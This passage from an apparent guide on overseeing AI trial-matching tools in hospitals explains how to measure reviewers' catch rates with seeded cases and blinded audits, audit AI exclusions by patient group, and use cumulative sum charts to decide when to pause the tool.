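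A tired coordinator might have opened the first report and entered 55%. That would have matched the AI's answer, so comparing the two answers would not have flagged a problem. The form therefore has a second check that does not depend on anyone's attention. Code compares the report date the coordinator entered with the date of the newest report for that test. If they differ, the coordinator cannot close the question without opening the newer report and giving a reason for not using it.

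The check fails if the correction exists only as a scanned letter from an outside laboratory, because neither the list nor the code would include it. For outside tests, the coordinator has to ask the laboratory for the current report before anyone calls the patient.

The man is ineligible, so in ordinary work the review ends here. The coordinator also tells his oncologist that the clinic notes contain a PD-L1 result that has since been replaced, because PD-L1 can also affect the choice of treatment outside the trial.

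**Performance status.** Suppose instead that the corrected report had given 60%, so the coordinator continued. The screen never shows the AI's grade for this criterion, because staff in Parikh's trial did worse at judging performance status with AI than without it. It shows an April clinic note that describes the man as managing well at home and a May physiotherapy note that records him resting most afternoons. Neither gives a grade. The coordinator enters "unknown" and sends both passages to the oncologist, who saw him on 11 May and records a grade of 1. If the oncologist had not replied, the answer would have stayed "unknown" and the man would have stayed on the list.

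If all three criteria were met, a second coordinator would answer the washout question from the same sources without seeing the earlier answers. The trial team chose this criterion because overlapping treatments could injure the patient.

The table shows the completed form, with the biomarker as it really was.

| Criterion | AI's answer | What the reviewer records | Result | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
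| 28 days since last treatment | Met, 20 April | Chemotherapy, 20 April, infusion record | Met, 42 days | Coordinator |
| PD-L1 of at least 50% | Met, 55%, 9 March | 40%, corrected report of 16 March | Not met | Coordinator |
| Performance status 0 or 1 | Hidden | Review already ended | Not assessed | Oncologist, if assessed |

The coordinator signs a statement that they opened the listed documents and that the answers are their own. The statement does not cover whether the patient is eligible, which the investigator still decides.

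Nobody has tested this protocol as a whole, and its parts have different degrees of support. Ghosh's result is a reason to drop a step that catches no errors rather than add more steps.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record an answer before seeing the AI's | Experiments with mixed results: forcing steps helped in Buçinca and colleagues' meal task and failed in psychiatric violence-risk decisions |
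| Show the source so that checking is quick | Experiments in other tasks, which found that explanations helped only when checking was easier than doing the task |
| Ask about each criterion separately | Reasoning |
| List every result by date and have code check for a newer one | Reasoning, prompted by the errors that people missed in Beck and colleagues' experiment |
| Require the same entries for accepting and correcting | An experiment showed the harm of unequal effort; the remedy rests on reasoning |
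| Hide the AI's performance status grade | One randomised trial found worse results with AI on this criterion; hiding the grade rests on reasoning |
| Have a second person read the washout criterion independently | Reasoning |
| Limit the number of patients per day | Reasoning, with indirect evidence on time pressure |

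## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A hospital that has set up a careful review still has to find out whether it works. Figures the software already records, such as how often reviewers agree with the AI, can look excellent even when reviewers miss most of the AI's errors.

### Why agreement and override rates mislead

Suppose coordinators review 400 of the tool's suggestions, each about a single criterion, and 40 are wrong. The coordinators change 12 suggestions, correcting nine errors and introducing three new ones.

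| AI's suggestion | Coordinators kept it | Coordinators changed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 357 | 3 | 360 |
| Wrong | 31 | 9 | 40 |
| Total | 388 | 12 | 400 |

The override rate, the share of all suggestions that reviewers change, is 12 in 400, or 3%, so agreement is 97%. The catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers correct, is 9 in 40, or 22.5%. Checking all 400 suggestions reduced the number of errors from 40 to 34, of which the coordinators missed 31 and introduced 3.

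A manager who sees only the 97% agreement rate can't tell this team from an excellent one. If the tool had made only 12 errors and the coordinators had corrected them all, agreement would also be 97%, but the catch rate would be 100%. A high catch rate can mislead too, because a coordinator who rejected every suggestion would catch all 40 errors but reject 360 correct suggestions. The hospital should therefore report the catch rate together with the share of correct suggestions that reviewers changed, which here is 3 in 360, or 0.8%.

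The override rate becomes more useful once the hospital knows how often the tool is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. In the example, coordinators who changed 12 suggestions corrected at most 12 of the 40 errors, so their catch rate is at most 30%. A higher override rate would prove much less, because 40 changes could mean that the coordinators caught every error or none.

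Reviewers may not notice when a tool starts to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students, with students making up more than a third of the group, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 reported it when asked directly.

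There were only two possible answers, and the AI always gave the wrong one in the last block, so the 58% is also the participants' catch rate. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy held steady throughout, but their final answers in the last block were 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is further evidence against relying on a forcing step alone. It also shows why recording the first answer is useful, because otherwise nobody would have known that these participants did better without the AI.

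A tool that goes from 90% to 0% within 40 cases is an extreme failure, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture. Real tools may fail more gradually, which would probably be harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect a malfunction than a physician treating one patient at a time, because they can compare many cases.

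We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often trial-matching reviewers catch errors in live use. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* rates the evidence on matching as only moderately mature because researchers have tested the tools mainly on past records or in simulated screening. Other clinical AI has a similar gap. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 systematic review, covers eleven studies of tools in use, none of which reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. One planned study comes closer. In the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, treating physicians record every error they detect in AI-written discharge documents, under seven headings that include omissions and unsupported statements. Calculating a catch rate would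 also require a count of the errors the physicians missed, which someone else would have to find.

### Seeded cases

Reviewers' catch rate can be measured with seeded cases, which are test cases with a known AI error placed among ordinary cases. Most of the experiments on automation bias described earlier used this method in a laboratory. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes it for routine work, to measure the catch rate over time and keep reviewers in the habit of checking. The proposal comes from the software field, not from hospitals, so a hospital that adopts it should start with a small pilot.

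*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which describes a way to test judgement of AI output in science, gives a sound order for building a test case. Someone first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy, then introduces a single known error. The paper uses an example from organic chemistry and warns that use in patient care would need validation with clinical cases and clinical experts. For trial matching, two experts would read a patient's full record and agree on the answer to each criterion. A staff member who does no reviewing would then change one of the AI's answers. Each case would contain only one planted error because a coordinator who rejected the patient after finding one of two would never reach the other, making the result hard to score.

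Testers must introduce errors only into the AI's output. Nobody should add a false result to a medical record or remove a document from it, because a clinician might rely on the altered record when treating the patient.

A planted error is useful only if it resembles the errors the tool makes. Reviewers would easily notice an ejection fraction of 550%, so planting one would test almost nothing. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, describes AI errors that could pass a first look, such as a reasonable-sounding follow-up interval that is too long for a particular glaucoma patient, a missed link between two conditions, and advice that is now out of date. In trial matching, the planted error might be a PD-L1 result that a later report has replaced, or a washout period counted from the second-to-last infusion. To test for errors of omission, the hospital could use a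 patient like the woman with heart failure. The AI's output would state that she has no intolerance of SGLT2 inhibitors and omit the cardiology letter, which would remain in her chart for any coordinator who searched for it.

The chart also has to look current, because coordinators will soon learn to recognise the test if it contains notes from long after the supposed screening date. It is better to use the charts of patients who are awaiting prescreening now, once the experts have settled the correct answers.

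**Frequency.** With the earlier example's limit of 20 patients a day, one seeded case a day would give each coordinator 30 cases in six working weeks, which would take four and a half hours at 9 minutes each. More frequent seeding gives results sooner but makes errors more common than in ordinary work. A coordinator who checks three criteria for each of 20 patients reviews 60 suggestions a day. If the tool is right 98% of the time, about one of those is wrong, so one planted error a day already nearly doubles the number of errors. Several a day would probably make coordinators more alert than usual, and the measured catch rate would be too high. Seeded cases should come at irregular times for the same reason.

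**Telling staff.** Coordinators should know that some cases are seeded with errors, roughly how common these cases are and what the hospital will do with the results, but not which cases are seeded. Secret tests would damage trust once discovered, and a coordinator who finds an unexplained error might report it as a real malfunction. However, coordinators who expect tests may check more carefully, so the result is best read as an optimistic estimate of ordinary performance.

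To estimate how much attention matters, the hospital can use another step from *Known Good, Known Bad* and compare a neutral request with an explicit request to look for errors. If coordinators catch 70% of planted errors in the ordinary queue and 95% in a batch they have been told contains errors, they know how to find them but are not looking hard enough, or lack the time. If they catch 70% in both, they more likely lack knowledge or can't see the right documents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends periodically testing reviewers without the machine's help, which would show whether they can do the task alone.

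Each seeded case attaches a planted error to a real patient, so the planted answer must never reach the person who makes the calls. The software should hold every seeded case after review, replace the planted answer with the verified one, and only then add the patient to the call list or leave them off it. This applies to planted exclusions too, since an eligible patient would otherwise lose a chance at the trial. Each day, someone who does no reviewing should check that the number of seeded cases taken out equals the number put in. If the numbers differ, nobody should call any patient from that batch until someone finds the missing case. The hospital should also exclude planted errors from its figures on the tool's accuracy.

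Suppose the coordinators catch 21 of 30 planted errors. The catch rate is 70%, but 30 cases are few, and another 30 would probably give a different figure. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a percentage, gives the limits as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 30, this comes to (0.764 ± 0.176) / 1.128, or about 52% to 83%. The coordinators may be missing one error in six or nearly half of them. With 70 caught out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 78%.

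Small changes from one round to the next therefore mean little. If the true catch rate stayed at 70%, the number of errors caught out of 30 would still differ by five or more between two rounds about one time in five, so a drop from 21 to 16 is weak evidence that standards are slipping. Ranking individual coordinators on ten cases each is also unwise, because the interval for someone who catches 9 of 10 runs from 60% to 98%.

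### Blinded second review

Seeded cases can only test for errors that someone thought to plant. To find other errors, a second reader takes a random sample of suggestions that coordinators have already reviewed and judges each patient's eligibility without seeing the AI's answer or the coordinator's. The sample has to include suggestions that coordinators accepted, because those contain the missed errors.

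The second reader also needs access to the full record. A reader who sees only the tool's extracts will miss whatever the tool left out, and the audit will record the wrong answer as correct.

A simple random sample is often too small to estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch. Of 100 suggestions drawn from the 400 in the example, about 10 would be wrong, and the coordinators would have corrected about 2 of those. The 95% confidence interval for a catch rate of 2 in 10 runs from 6% to 51%.

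Sampling the accepted and changed suggestions separately is more efficient. The second reader could judge all 12 suggestions that the coordinators changed and a random quarter of the 388 they accepted, which is 97. Suppose this turns up 9 good corrections and 8 missed errors. Because the reader saw only a quarter of the accepted suggestions, the 8 missed errors are multiplied by four to estimate a total of 32. The estimated catch rate is then 9 out of 41, or 22%, close to the true 22.5%. Forgetting to multiply by four would give 9 out of 17, or 53%.

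This estimate is rough. Eight errors in a sample of 97 are consistent with about 16 to 60 errors among all 388, so the catch rate could be between 13% and 36%. Even so, 109 readings were enough to show that the coordinators miss most of the tool's errors, which was not apparent from the 97% agreement.

### Exclusion audits

Neither measurement includes patients whom the AI ruled out and no coordinator reviewed, so finding errors among them requires an exclusion audit. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review focused on gynaecology, notes that omissions are harder to detect than visible errors and recommends periodic audits of AI output against the source records. No study in the literature it examined had evaluated whether such measures reduce harm.

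In the running example, the tool excluded 675 of 1,000 patients, and 9 of the 675 are eligible. If an auditor draws 150 of the 675 at random, the sample will contain 2 of the 9 on average, but it may contain none. Each of the nine has a 525 in 675 chance, or about 78%, of being left out of the sample. The chance that all nine are left out is roughly (525/675)⁹, or 10%, so about one audit in ten would find no wrongly excluded patients.

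By the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit is the error rate p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors in n cases. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n when p is small. For 150 charts with no errors, the limit is 2%, or 13 to 14 patients among the 675. An exact calculation gives 11, because the sample includes more than a fifth of the list. Even if an audit of 150 exclusions finds no errors, the tool could still be missing more than a tenth of the trial's eligible patients.

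| Charts in the sample | Chance that it contains none of the 9 missed patients | Missed patients possible if the audit finds none, by the rule of three | Hours at 9 minutes | Hours at 37 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 34% | 27 | 11 | 46 |
| 150 | 10% | 14 | 23 | 93 |
| 190 | 5% | 11 | 29 | 117 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 7 | 45 | 185 |

The first row shows what the coordinators in the earlier example could manage in their 11 spare hours. It is a weak audit for one round of screening, but the hospital can pool the results from several rounds if the tool, the trial and the kind of patients stay the same.

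An audit that finds errors leaves almost as much uncertainty. If it finds two missed patients in a sample of 150, the estimate is nine in all, but the true number could be from 2 to about 32. The calculations also assume the auditor recognises every eligible patient. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding none in 150 charts rises from 10% to 17%. An auditor who knows that the AI excluded everyone in the sample will expect to agree with it, so it helps to mix in some charts that the AI flagged, without identifying them.

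Focusing the same effort on charts where errors are more likely can help more than enlarging the sample. Suppose the tool excluded 200 of the 675 patients on a single free-text criterion, and 7 of the 9 missed patients are among them. If the auditor reviews 100 charts from these 200 and 50 from the other 475, the chance of finding none of the nine falls from 10% to below 1%. To estimate the total, the auditor then counts each error in the first group as 2 patients and each error in the second as 9.5. The hospital should still sample the second group because it may be mistaken about where the tool makes errors.

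Any eligible patient the audit finds goes back on the list the same day. The auditor should also record which criterion the AI got wrong, since one misread phrase may have excluded many other patients.

### Auditing by patient group

A tool can have an acceptable overall miss rate and still miss many patients in one group. Suppose 20 of 100 eligible patients have short records because they rarely see a doctor. If the tool misses 5 of these 20 and 4 of the other 80, its miss rate is 25% for patients with short records and 5% for the rest, but 9% overall.

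A random sample may not reveal this. If 150 of the 675 excluded patients have short records, a random sample of 150 exclusions will include only about 33 of them and has a 28% chance of missing all five who were eligible. If the auditor instead samples 75 patients with short records and 75 others, that chance falls to 3%. But this means checking fewer of the other patients, so the chance of missing all four eligible patients in that group rises from 36% to 54%. To estimate the total number of missed patients, the auditor counts each error among the short records as 2 patients and each error among the others as 7.

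The comparison should use the share of eligible patients the tool wrongly excluded. Five such patients are a quarter of the eligible patients in their group, even though they are only 3% of its 150 exclusions. To calculate the share, the hospital also needs the number of eligible patients in the group that the tool found, which the review of matches provides.

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors for some groups of patients than for others, for instance when much of a patient's history is in another hospital's records or a scanned letter. The hospital can test this by spreading seeded cases across the groups, but it will need more of them. If coordinators catch 10 of 15 seeded errors in one group, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 42% to 85%, which is too wide for a useful comparison with other groups.

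It is best to choose a few groups in advance, with a reason for each, such as patients with short records, patients who need an interpreter, or groups under-represented in earlier trials. If a hospital compares ten groups that don't differ, using the customary 5% threshold for each, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. If it finds a difference this way, it should check a fresh sample before concluding that the tool is unfair. Staff should still call any eligible patient they find during the comparison at once.

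### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these measurements need a reference answer, and experts sometimes disagree about it. Claessens and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for the two oncologists in PANCR-AI. Kappa measures how much two people agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The correction for chance matters in trial matching because most patients are ineligible. Suppose two experts each judge 100 patients, each calls 10 of them eligible, and they agree on 94. If each had chosen 10 at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67, well below the raw agreement of 0.94.

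Disagreement among experts about what counts as an error can change the catch rate considerably. In the example of 400 suggestions, reviewers corrected 9 of 40 errors (22.5%). If the experts disagree about whether 8 of those 40 were errors, and 6 of the 9 corrections were among those 8, reviewers caught only 3 of the 32 undisputed errors (9%). The hospital should publish both figures, because whoever chose between them could make the review look better or worse.

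When two experts disagree, each should point to the passage behind their answer before a third expert votes. Often one of them has overlooked a document, and the disagreement disappears once they see it. If the record doesn't contain the deciding fact, the reference answer should be "unknown", and a confident "met" or "not met" from the AI counts as an error even if it later turns out to be true.

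Sometimes both experts have read the same facts but interpret the criterion differently. A protocol may require "no recent infection" without defining "recent", and a majority vote among hospital staff can't settle what the sponsor meant. The investigator should ask the sponsor, write down the answer and apply it to every patient, including those already screened. Two competent clinicians may reasonably choose neighbouring grades for performance status, so the reference answer can be a range, and only answers outside it count as errors. Such cases are poor choices for seeding, because a coordinator could make a reasonable judgement and still be marked wrong.

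The AI's answer should not be used to settle a disagreement. If it breaks the tie, the reference answers move closer to the tool's, and the tool's measured error rate falls even though the tool has not improved.

### Review time as a warning sign

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, and a very short time can show that no review happened. The best-known example is from health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American insurer Cigna that compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. When the two don't match, company doctors sign off on the denial. According to the report, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

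At that rate, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours. The rate is an average from internal company documents. It doesn't mean that anyone timed each decision, because the doctors approved denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 took about 10 seconds, which is even faster at 0.2 seconds each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, it describes PxDx as simple sorting of codes, without algorithms or AI, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that 94% of the claims it covers are paid automatically. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company maintains that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, in batches of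 no more than 50. In its fuller reply, Cigna does not mention the 1.2 seconds or offer another figure.

Patients sued in California in July 2023, and the courts have not settled the matter. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) repeats the 1.2-second figure as the plaintiffs' allegation, not as a finding. The judge accepted Cigna's evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but, as Courthouse News reported, let part of the case continue, including the claim that Cigna breached its duty to plan members. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

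Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 patients asked a California federal court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The court and the timing match this case. Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna file its opposition by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs reply by 15 March. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

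Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But a long review doesn't prove that someone read the file carefully, because the time may include a phone call, a lunch break or a search through the wrong documents. A short review isn't always a bad one either. Reviewers at Memorial Sloan Kettering took 43 seconds for a referred case, in a process that was 98.6% accurate.

A better display can also shorten review time without meaningfully improving accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of general AI agents. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the AI's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A hospital that measured only review time and confidence could wrongly conclude that such a display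 had made its reviewers more accurate.

The average review time is less useful than the number of reviews that were too short for the coordinator to have read the required material. The hospital can time how long its own staff need to open the required documents and read the deciding lines. If that takes at least 40 seconds and the log shows 30 of 325 patients reviewed in less, those 30 charts should go to a blinded second reader before anyone calls the patients. The coordinator may have a good explanation, such as having read the chart the day before. Setting a minimum time as a target would be a mistake, because coordinators could meet it by leaving the chart open.

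## Deciding whether to pause, and how much

A hospital should stop using the tool at once after some events, such as the enrolment of an ineligible patient whom the tool had wrongly matched. A slow rise in errors is harder to act on because it looks like chance at first, so the hospital needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop treating it as chance. In either case, it is often enough to pause the tool for only one criterion, trial, site or patient group.

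### Events that justify an immediate pause

Suppose the woman with heart failure enrols in the trial before anyone finds the cardiology letter that records her intolerance of SGLT2 inhibitors. The tool, the coordinator and the formal screening all missed it, so this kind of error can get past every check, though one case isn't enough to tell how often it does. The hospital should stop relying on the tool for drug intolerance in every trial that asks about it, because the search that missed this letter has probably missed others. If the team knows why the tool missed the letter, it can keep using the tool for the remaining criteria. If not, the trial should return to manual screening until the team finds the cause.

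A protocol amendment that nobody has loaded into the tool is a simpler problem. If the sponsor of the lung cancer trial lengthens the washout period from 28 to 42 days, a tool with the old protocol will still pass patients at 35 days. An audit against the same old protocol would find no error, because the tool is following that protocol correctly. The hospital can limit the pause to that trial, and a coordinator can check the washout period by hand while the tool continues to check the criteria that the amendment did not change.

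An unannounced change of model calls for a full pause. All the hospital's figures, including sensitivity and the error rate on each criterion, were measured on the old model, and the new one may differ on any of them. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* lists a model or vendor change without revalidation among its triggers for suspending a tool. The hospital can look for such changes by storing the version number with each answer and by running the same set of old records through the tool every week. A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. The hospital should compare the number of changed answers with the number it usually sees between two runs.

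Data feeds can fail without an error message. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, warn that even a routine update of the record system can change the definitions of the variables a model depends on. If the medication feed breaks, a patient with an empty medication list looks like a patient who takes no drugs, and so passes every criterion that excludes people for taking a particular drug. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends suspending a system whenever a required input is unavailable. For trial matching, the hospital need only pause automated checks of the criteria that use the broken feed, provided it knows which they are. A daily count of incoming documents of each type would reveal most failures.

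When no qualified reviewer is available, the tool can keep running, since it may still be working properly. Its suggestions should wait in a queue so that nobody calls a patient based on an unchecked one. If only the oncologist who grades performance status is away, only the patients who need that grade have to wait.

| Event | Is a partial pause enough? |
|---|---|
| An ineligible patient enrolled after an AI error passed review | Yes, for that criterion in every trial that uses it, once the team knows the cause; until then, stop the tool for the whole trial |
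| A protocol amendment is not loaded | Yes, for the changed criteria in that trial |
| The model changed without notice | No, unless some trials still run on the old version |
| A data feed is broken | Yes, for the criteria that depend on it, if the hospital knows which they are |
| No qualified reviewer is available | Yes, the tool can run but its suggestions wait |

The framework in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* adds two more triggers, a security incident and the sponsor's withdrawal of its agreement. It also sets one of the few published numerical limits, which is that no ineligible patients should enter the screening log during a pilot. A single ineligible patient is a sensible trigger for enrolment, but a limit of zero is unworkable for the screening log. In the running example the tool makes 234 false matches, so reviewers who caught 90% of them would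 still pass 23. Manual screeners pass ineligible patients too, so a hospital can't use this limit to judge whether the tool is worse than its existing process. Nobody has yet tested the framework at a real site.

Guidance from other fields leaves the hospital to set its own thresholds. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, asks for thresholds that are clinically relevant and fixed in advance. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, with temporary suspension when safety is at risk. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* proposes that research ethics boards require such triggers in the monitoring plan. Setting the limits in advance matters because a team that has come to depend on a tool can find reasons to put off pausing it.

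### A cumulative sum chart

To detect a rising error rate, the hospital could use a cumulative sum chart, which updates after every audited case. Comparing each month's percentage with the last would mean waiting until the end of the month, and in a small sample the percentage would swing up and down by chance. The chart is based on a method Page published in 1954, and hospitals have since used it to monitor surgical results.

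Suppose an auditor checks a random sample of judgements about individual eligibility criteria that coordinators have already reviewed, and the hospital will accept an error rate of 5% but not 10%. The team in the earlier example left errors in 34 of 400 judgements, or 8.5%, which is uncomfortably close to 10%.

The chart keeps a running score. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, give the general formula, which for these two rates becomes

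new sum = max(0, old sum + w)

where w = ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693 for an error, and w = ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054 for a correct case.

Each error adds 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, to the running total because an error is twice as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. A correct case is only slightly less likely at the unacceptable rate, so it subtracts very little, and about 13 correct cases are needed to cancel one error.

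The sum never falls below zero. Without that floor, a long run of correct cases would hide a later decline in accuracy. For example, 200 correct cases in a row would bring the sum down to −10.8, and the tool would then have to make 16 errors in quick succession to bring it back to zero.

The hospital also sets a limit, and acts when the sum reaches it. The table follows 29 audited cases.

| Audited case | Result | Sum afterwards |
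|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Correct | 0 |
| 4 | Error | 0.693 |
| 5 to 8 | Correct | 0.477 |
| 9 | Error | 1.170 |
| 10 to 14 | Correct | 0.900 |
| 15 | Error | 1.593 |
| 16 to 17 | Correct | 1.485 |
| 18 | Error | 2.178 |
| 19 to 24 | Correct | 1.854 |
| 25 | Error | 2.547 |
| 26 to 28 | Correct | 2.385 |
| 29 | Error | 3.078 |

The hospital acts at case 18 with a limit of 2 and at case 29 with a limit of 3. If the auditor checks one judgement in ten, the higher limit lets about 110 more judgements through before the hospital acts. The hospital could also use both limits, treating 2 as a warning to look for a cause and 3 as the point to pause.

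### False alarms and delay

This was an unusually bad run, with six errors in 29 cases, so the chart crossed its limit quickly. A tool whose error rate has only just reached 10% takes longer to detect. A tool still at 5% will also cross the limit eventually, because errors sometimes cluster by chance. The table gives the average number of cases before the chart, starting from zero, crosses the limit, and converts it into weeks for a hospital that audits 20 cases a week.

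| Limit | Cases before a false alarm, at 5% errors | Cases before detection, at 10% errors | Weeks before a false alarm | Weeks before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370 | 66 | 19 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,270 | 111 | 63 | 6 |
| 3.5 | 2,150 | 133 | 107 | 7 |

Raising the limit from 2 to 3 makes false alarms less than a third as frequent and delays detection by about 45 cases. Even at 3, a hospital whose tool is performing acceptably has slightly more than a 50% chance of a false alarm within a year. The right limit depends on how the hospital responds to a signal. A false alarm every few months is tolerable if a coordinator then checks one criterion by hand for a week, but the limit should be higher if the hospital shuts down the tool for twelve trials.

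Other applications show the same trade-off between fewer false alarms and faster detection, at different scales. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used CUSUM charts to track births at a Bristol hospital, counting babies in poor condition five minutes after delivery. Among women having a first baby, raising the alarm limit from 1 to 1.5 lengthened the average wait for a false alarm from 1,730 deliveries to 4,420, but also lengthened the average wait to detect a real 50% increase from 710 to 1,300. The waits were long because the outcome was rare, at 0.6% of births.

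A limit that suits one setting therefore may not suit another. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), a paper on monitoring hospitals' surgical results, gives limits between 2.62 and 4.72 for a chart designed to detect a doubled failure rate, with the highest limits for the busiest hospitals. Each limit gives about a 10% chance of a false alarm in six years. The published version of *CGR-CUSUM* also describes an earlier monthly procedure with a limit of 3.5. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* likewise treats the number of patients as something the chart's design must account for. A hospital should decide how many false alarms it can tolerate, then calculate its limit from that and its own audit volume.

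The chart has weaknesses that the limit doesn't fix. On average, the sum rises only when more than about 7.2% of cases are wrong, so a tool with a steady 7% error rate could easily run for three months without the sum reaching 3. The audited cases also have to be a random sample. An exclusion audit that concentrates on patients with a single failed criterion will find a higher error rate than the tool has overall, and entering those cases in this chart would soon cause a false alarm. They need a separate chart with its own acceptable error rate.

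Sibanda and Sibanda advise that the first step after a signal should be to check that the data are accurate. In trial matching, the data may be wrong because the auditor misread a criterion or used an old protocol. At the warning limit, the hospital can check while the tool runs. At the stop limit, pausing before checking is safer, because the check takes a day or two and the effects of treatment on a wrongly enrolled patient may be irreversible.

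Some hospitals may not have enough audited cases for any of this. They can still look for warning signs in the tool's own output, which needs no expert review. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study, used cumulative sum charts to track how often chest X-ray software reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. A trial-matching team could do the same with the share of patients flagged. If the tool usually flags about 325 of every 1,000 patients and one month flags 420, chance alone would very rarely produce that rise. The cause may be a change in the patients rather than the tool, though, and the flagged share would stay the same if the tool began to miss eligible patients and match ineligible ones in equal numbers. Hospitals should also keep their logs for much longer than 30 days, because the X-ray study lost part of its results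 when the platform deleted raw monitoring data after that period and the researchers tried to retrieve one site's data too late.

### Matching the pause to the trend

Before deciding how much to pause, the hospital should sort the recent errors by criterion, trial and site. If the errors are concentrated in one criterion, such as six errors about washout periods, the hospital can stop using the tool for that criterion and keep using it for the rest. If the six errors are spread across six criteria, there is no single criterion to pause, and the hospital should stop the tool entirely.

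A falling catch rate is a different problem, because the tool may be working as well as before while its reviewers have become tired, hurried or too trusting. The hospital can track seeded cases, which contain planted errors, on the same kind of chart. If missing 20% of these errors is acceptable and missing 40% is not, each miss adds 0.693 and each catch subtracts 0.288. Three misses in a row would pass a limit of 2, so the hospital would want a higher one. The hospital should first halve the daily caseload or bring in a second reader. If that doesn't restore the catch rate within a few days, the tool should stop judging the criteria on which an error could injure someone, since review was the protection against those errors.

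A widening gap between patient groups needs the most care, because the wrong kind of pause can widen it further. In the earlier example, the tool missed 5 of the 20 eligible patients who had short records. If the hospital switches the tool off for people with short records and nobody reviews their charts, it misses all 20. During the pause, the tool should not exclude these patients, and a coordinator should review their charts. If the hospital can't spare the staff, it may do less harm to leave the tool running for this group and audit more of its exclusions.

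Small groups also take a long time to monitor. If patients with short records make up a tenth of 20 audited cases a week, the chart gains only two of their cases a week, and reaching 111 takes more than a year. Auditing 20 cases a week from each of four groups would be faster, but one of the four charts would give a false alarm about every 16 weeks, compared with every 63 for a single chart. Sibanda and Sibanda warn of the same effect. The hospital therefore has reason to follow only two or three groups that it has good grounds to worry about, and to confirm any signal on a fresh sample.

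*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* describes a similar range of responses to falling performance, from review and recalibration to restriction and withdrawal, depending on the risk.

### Continuing compared with pausing

Once the hospital has confirmed that a trend is real, it still has to ask whether its patients would be better off without the tool, because manual screening also produces errors and reaches fewer people. The running example, in which all figures are illustrative, shows how the answer depends on the reviewers.

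If the hospital keeps matching automatically, the tool finds 91 of the 100 eligible patients and makes 234 false matches. Reviewers catch a share c of the false matches and pass the rest. If the hospital pauses the tool, staff screen 400 of the 1,000 patients by hand, about as many as they could read in the earlier 60 hours at 9 minutes a chart. They find 32 eligible patients and pass 18 ineligible ones.

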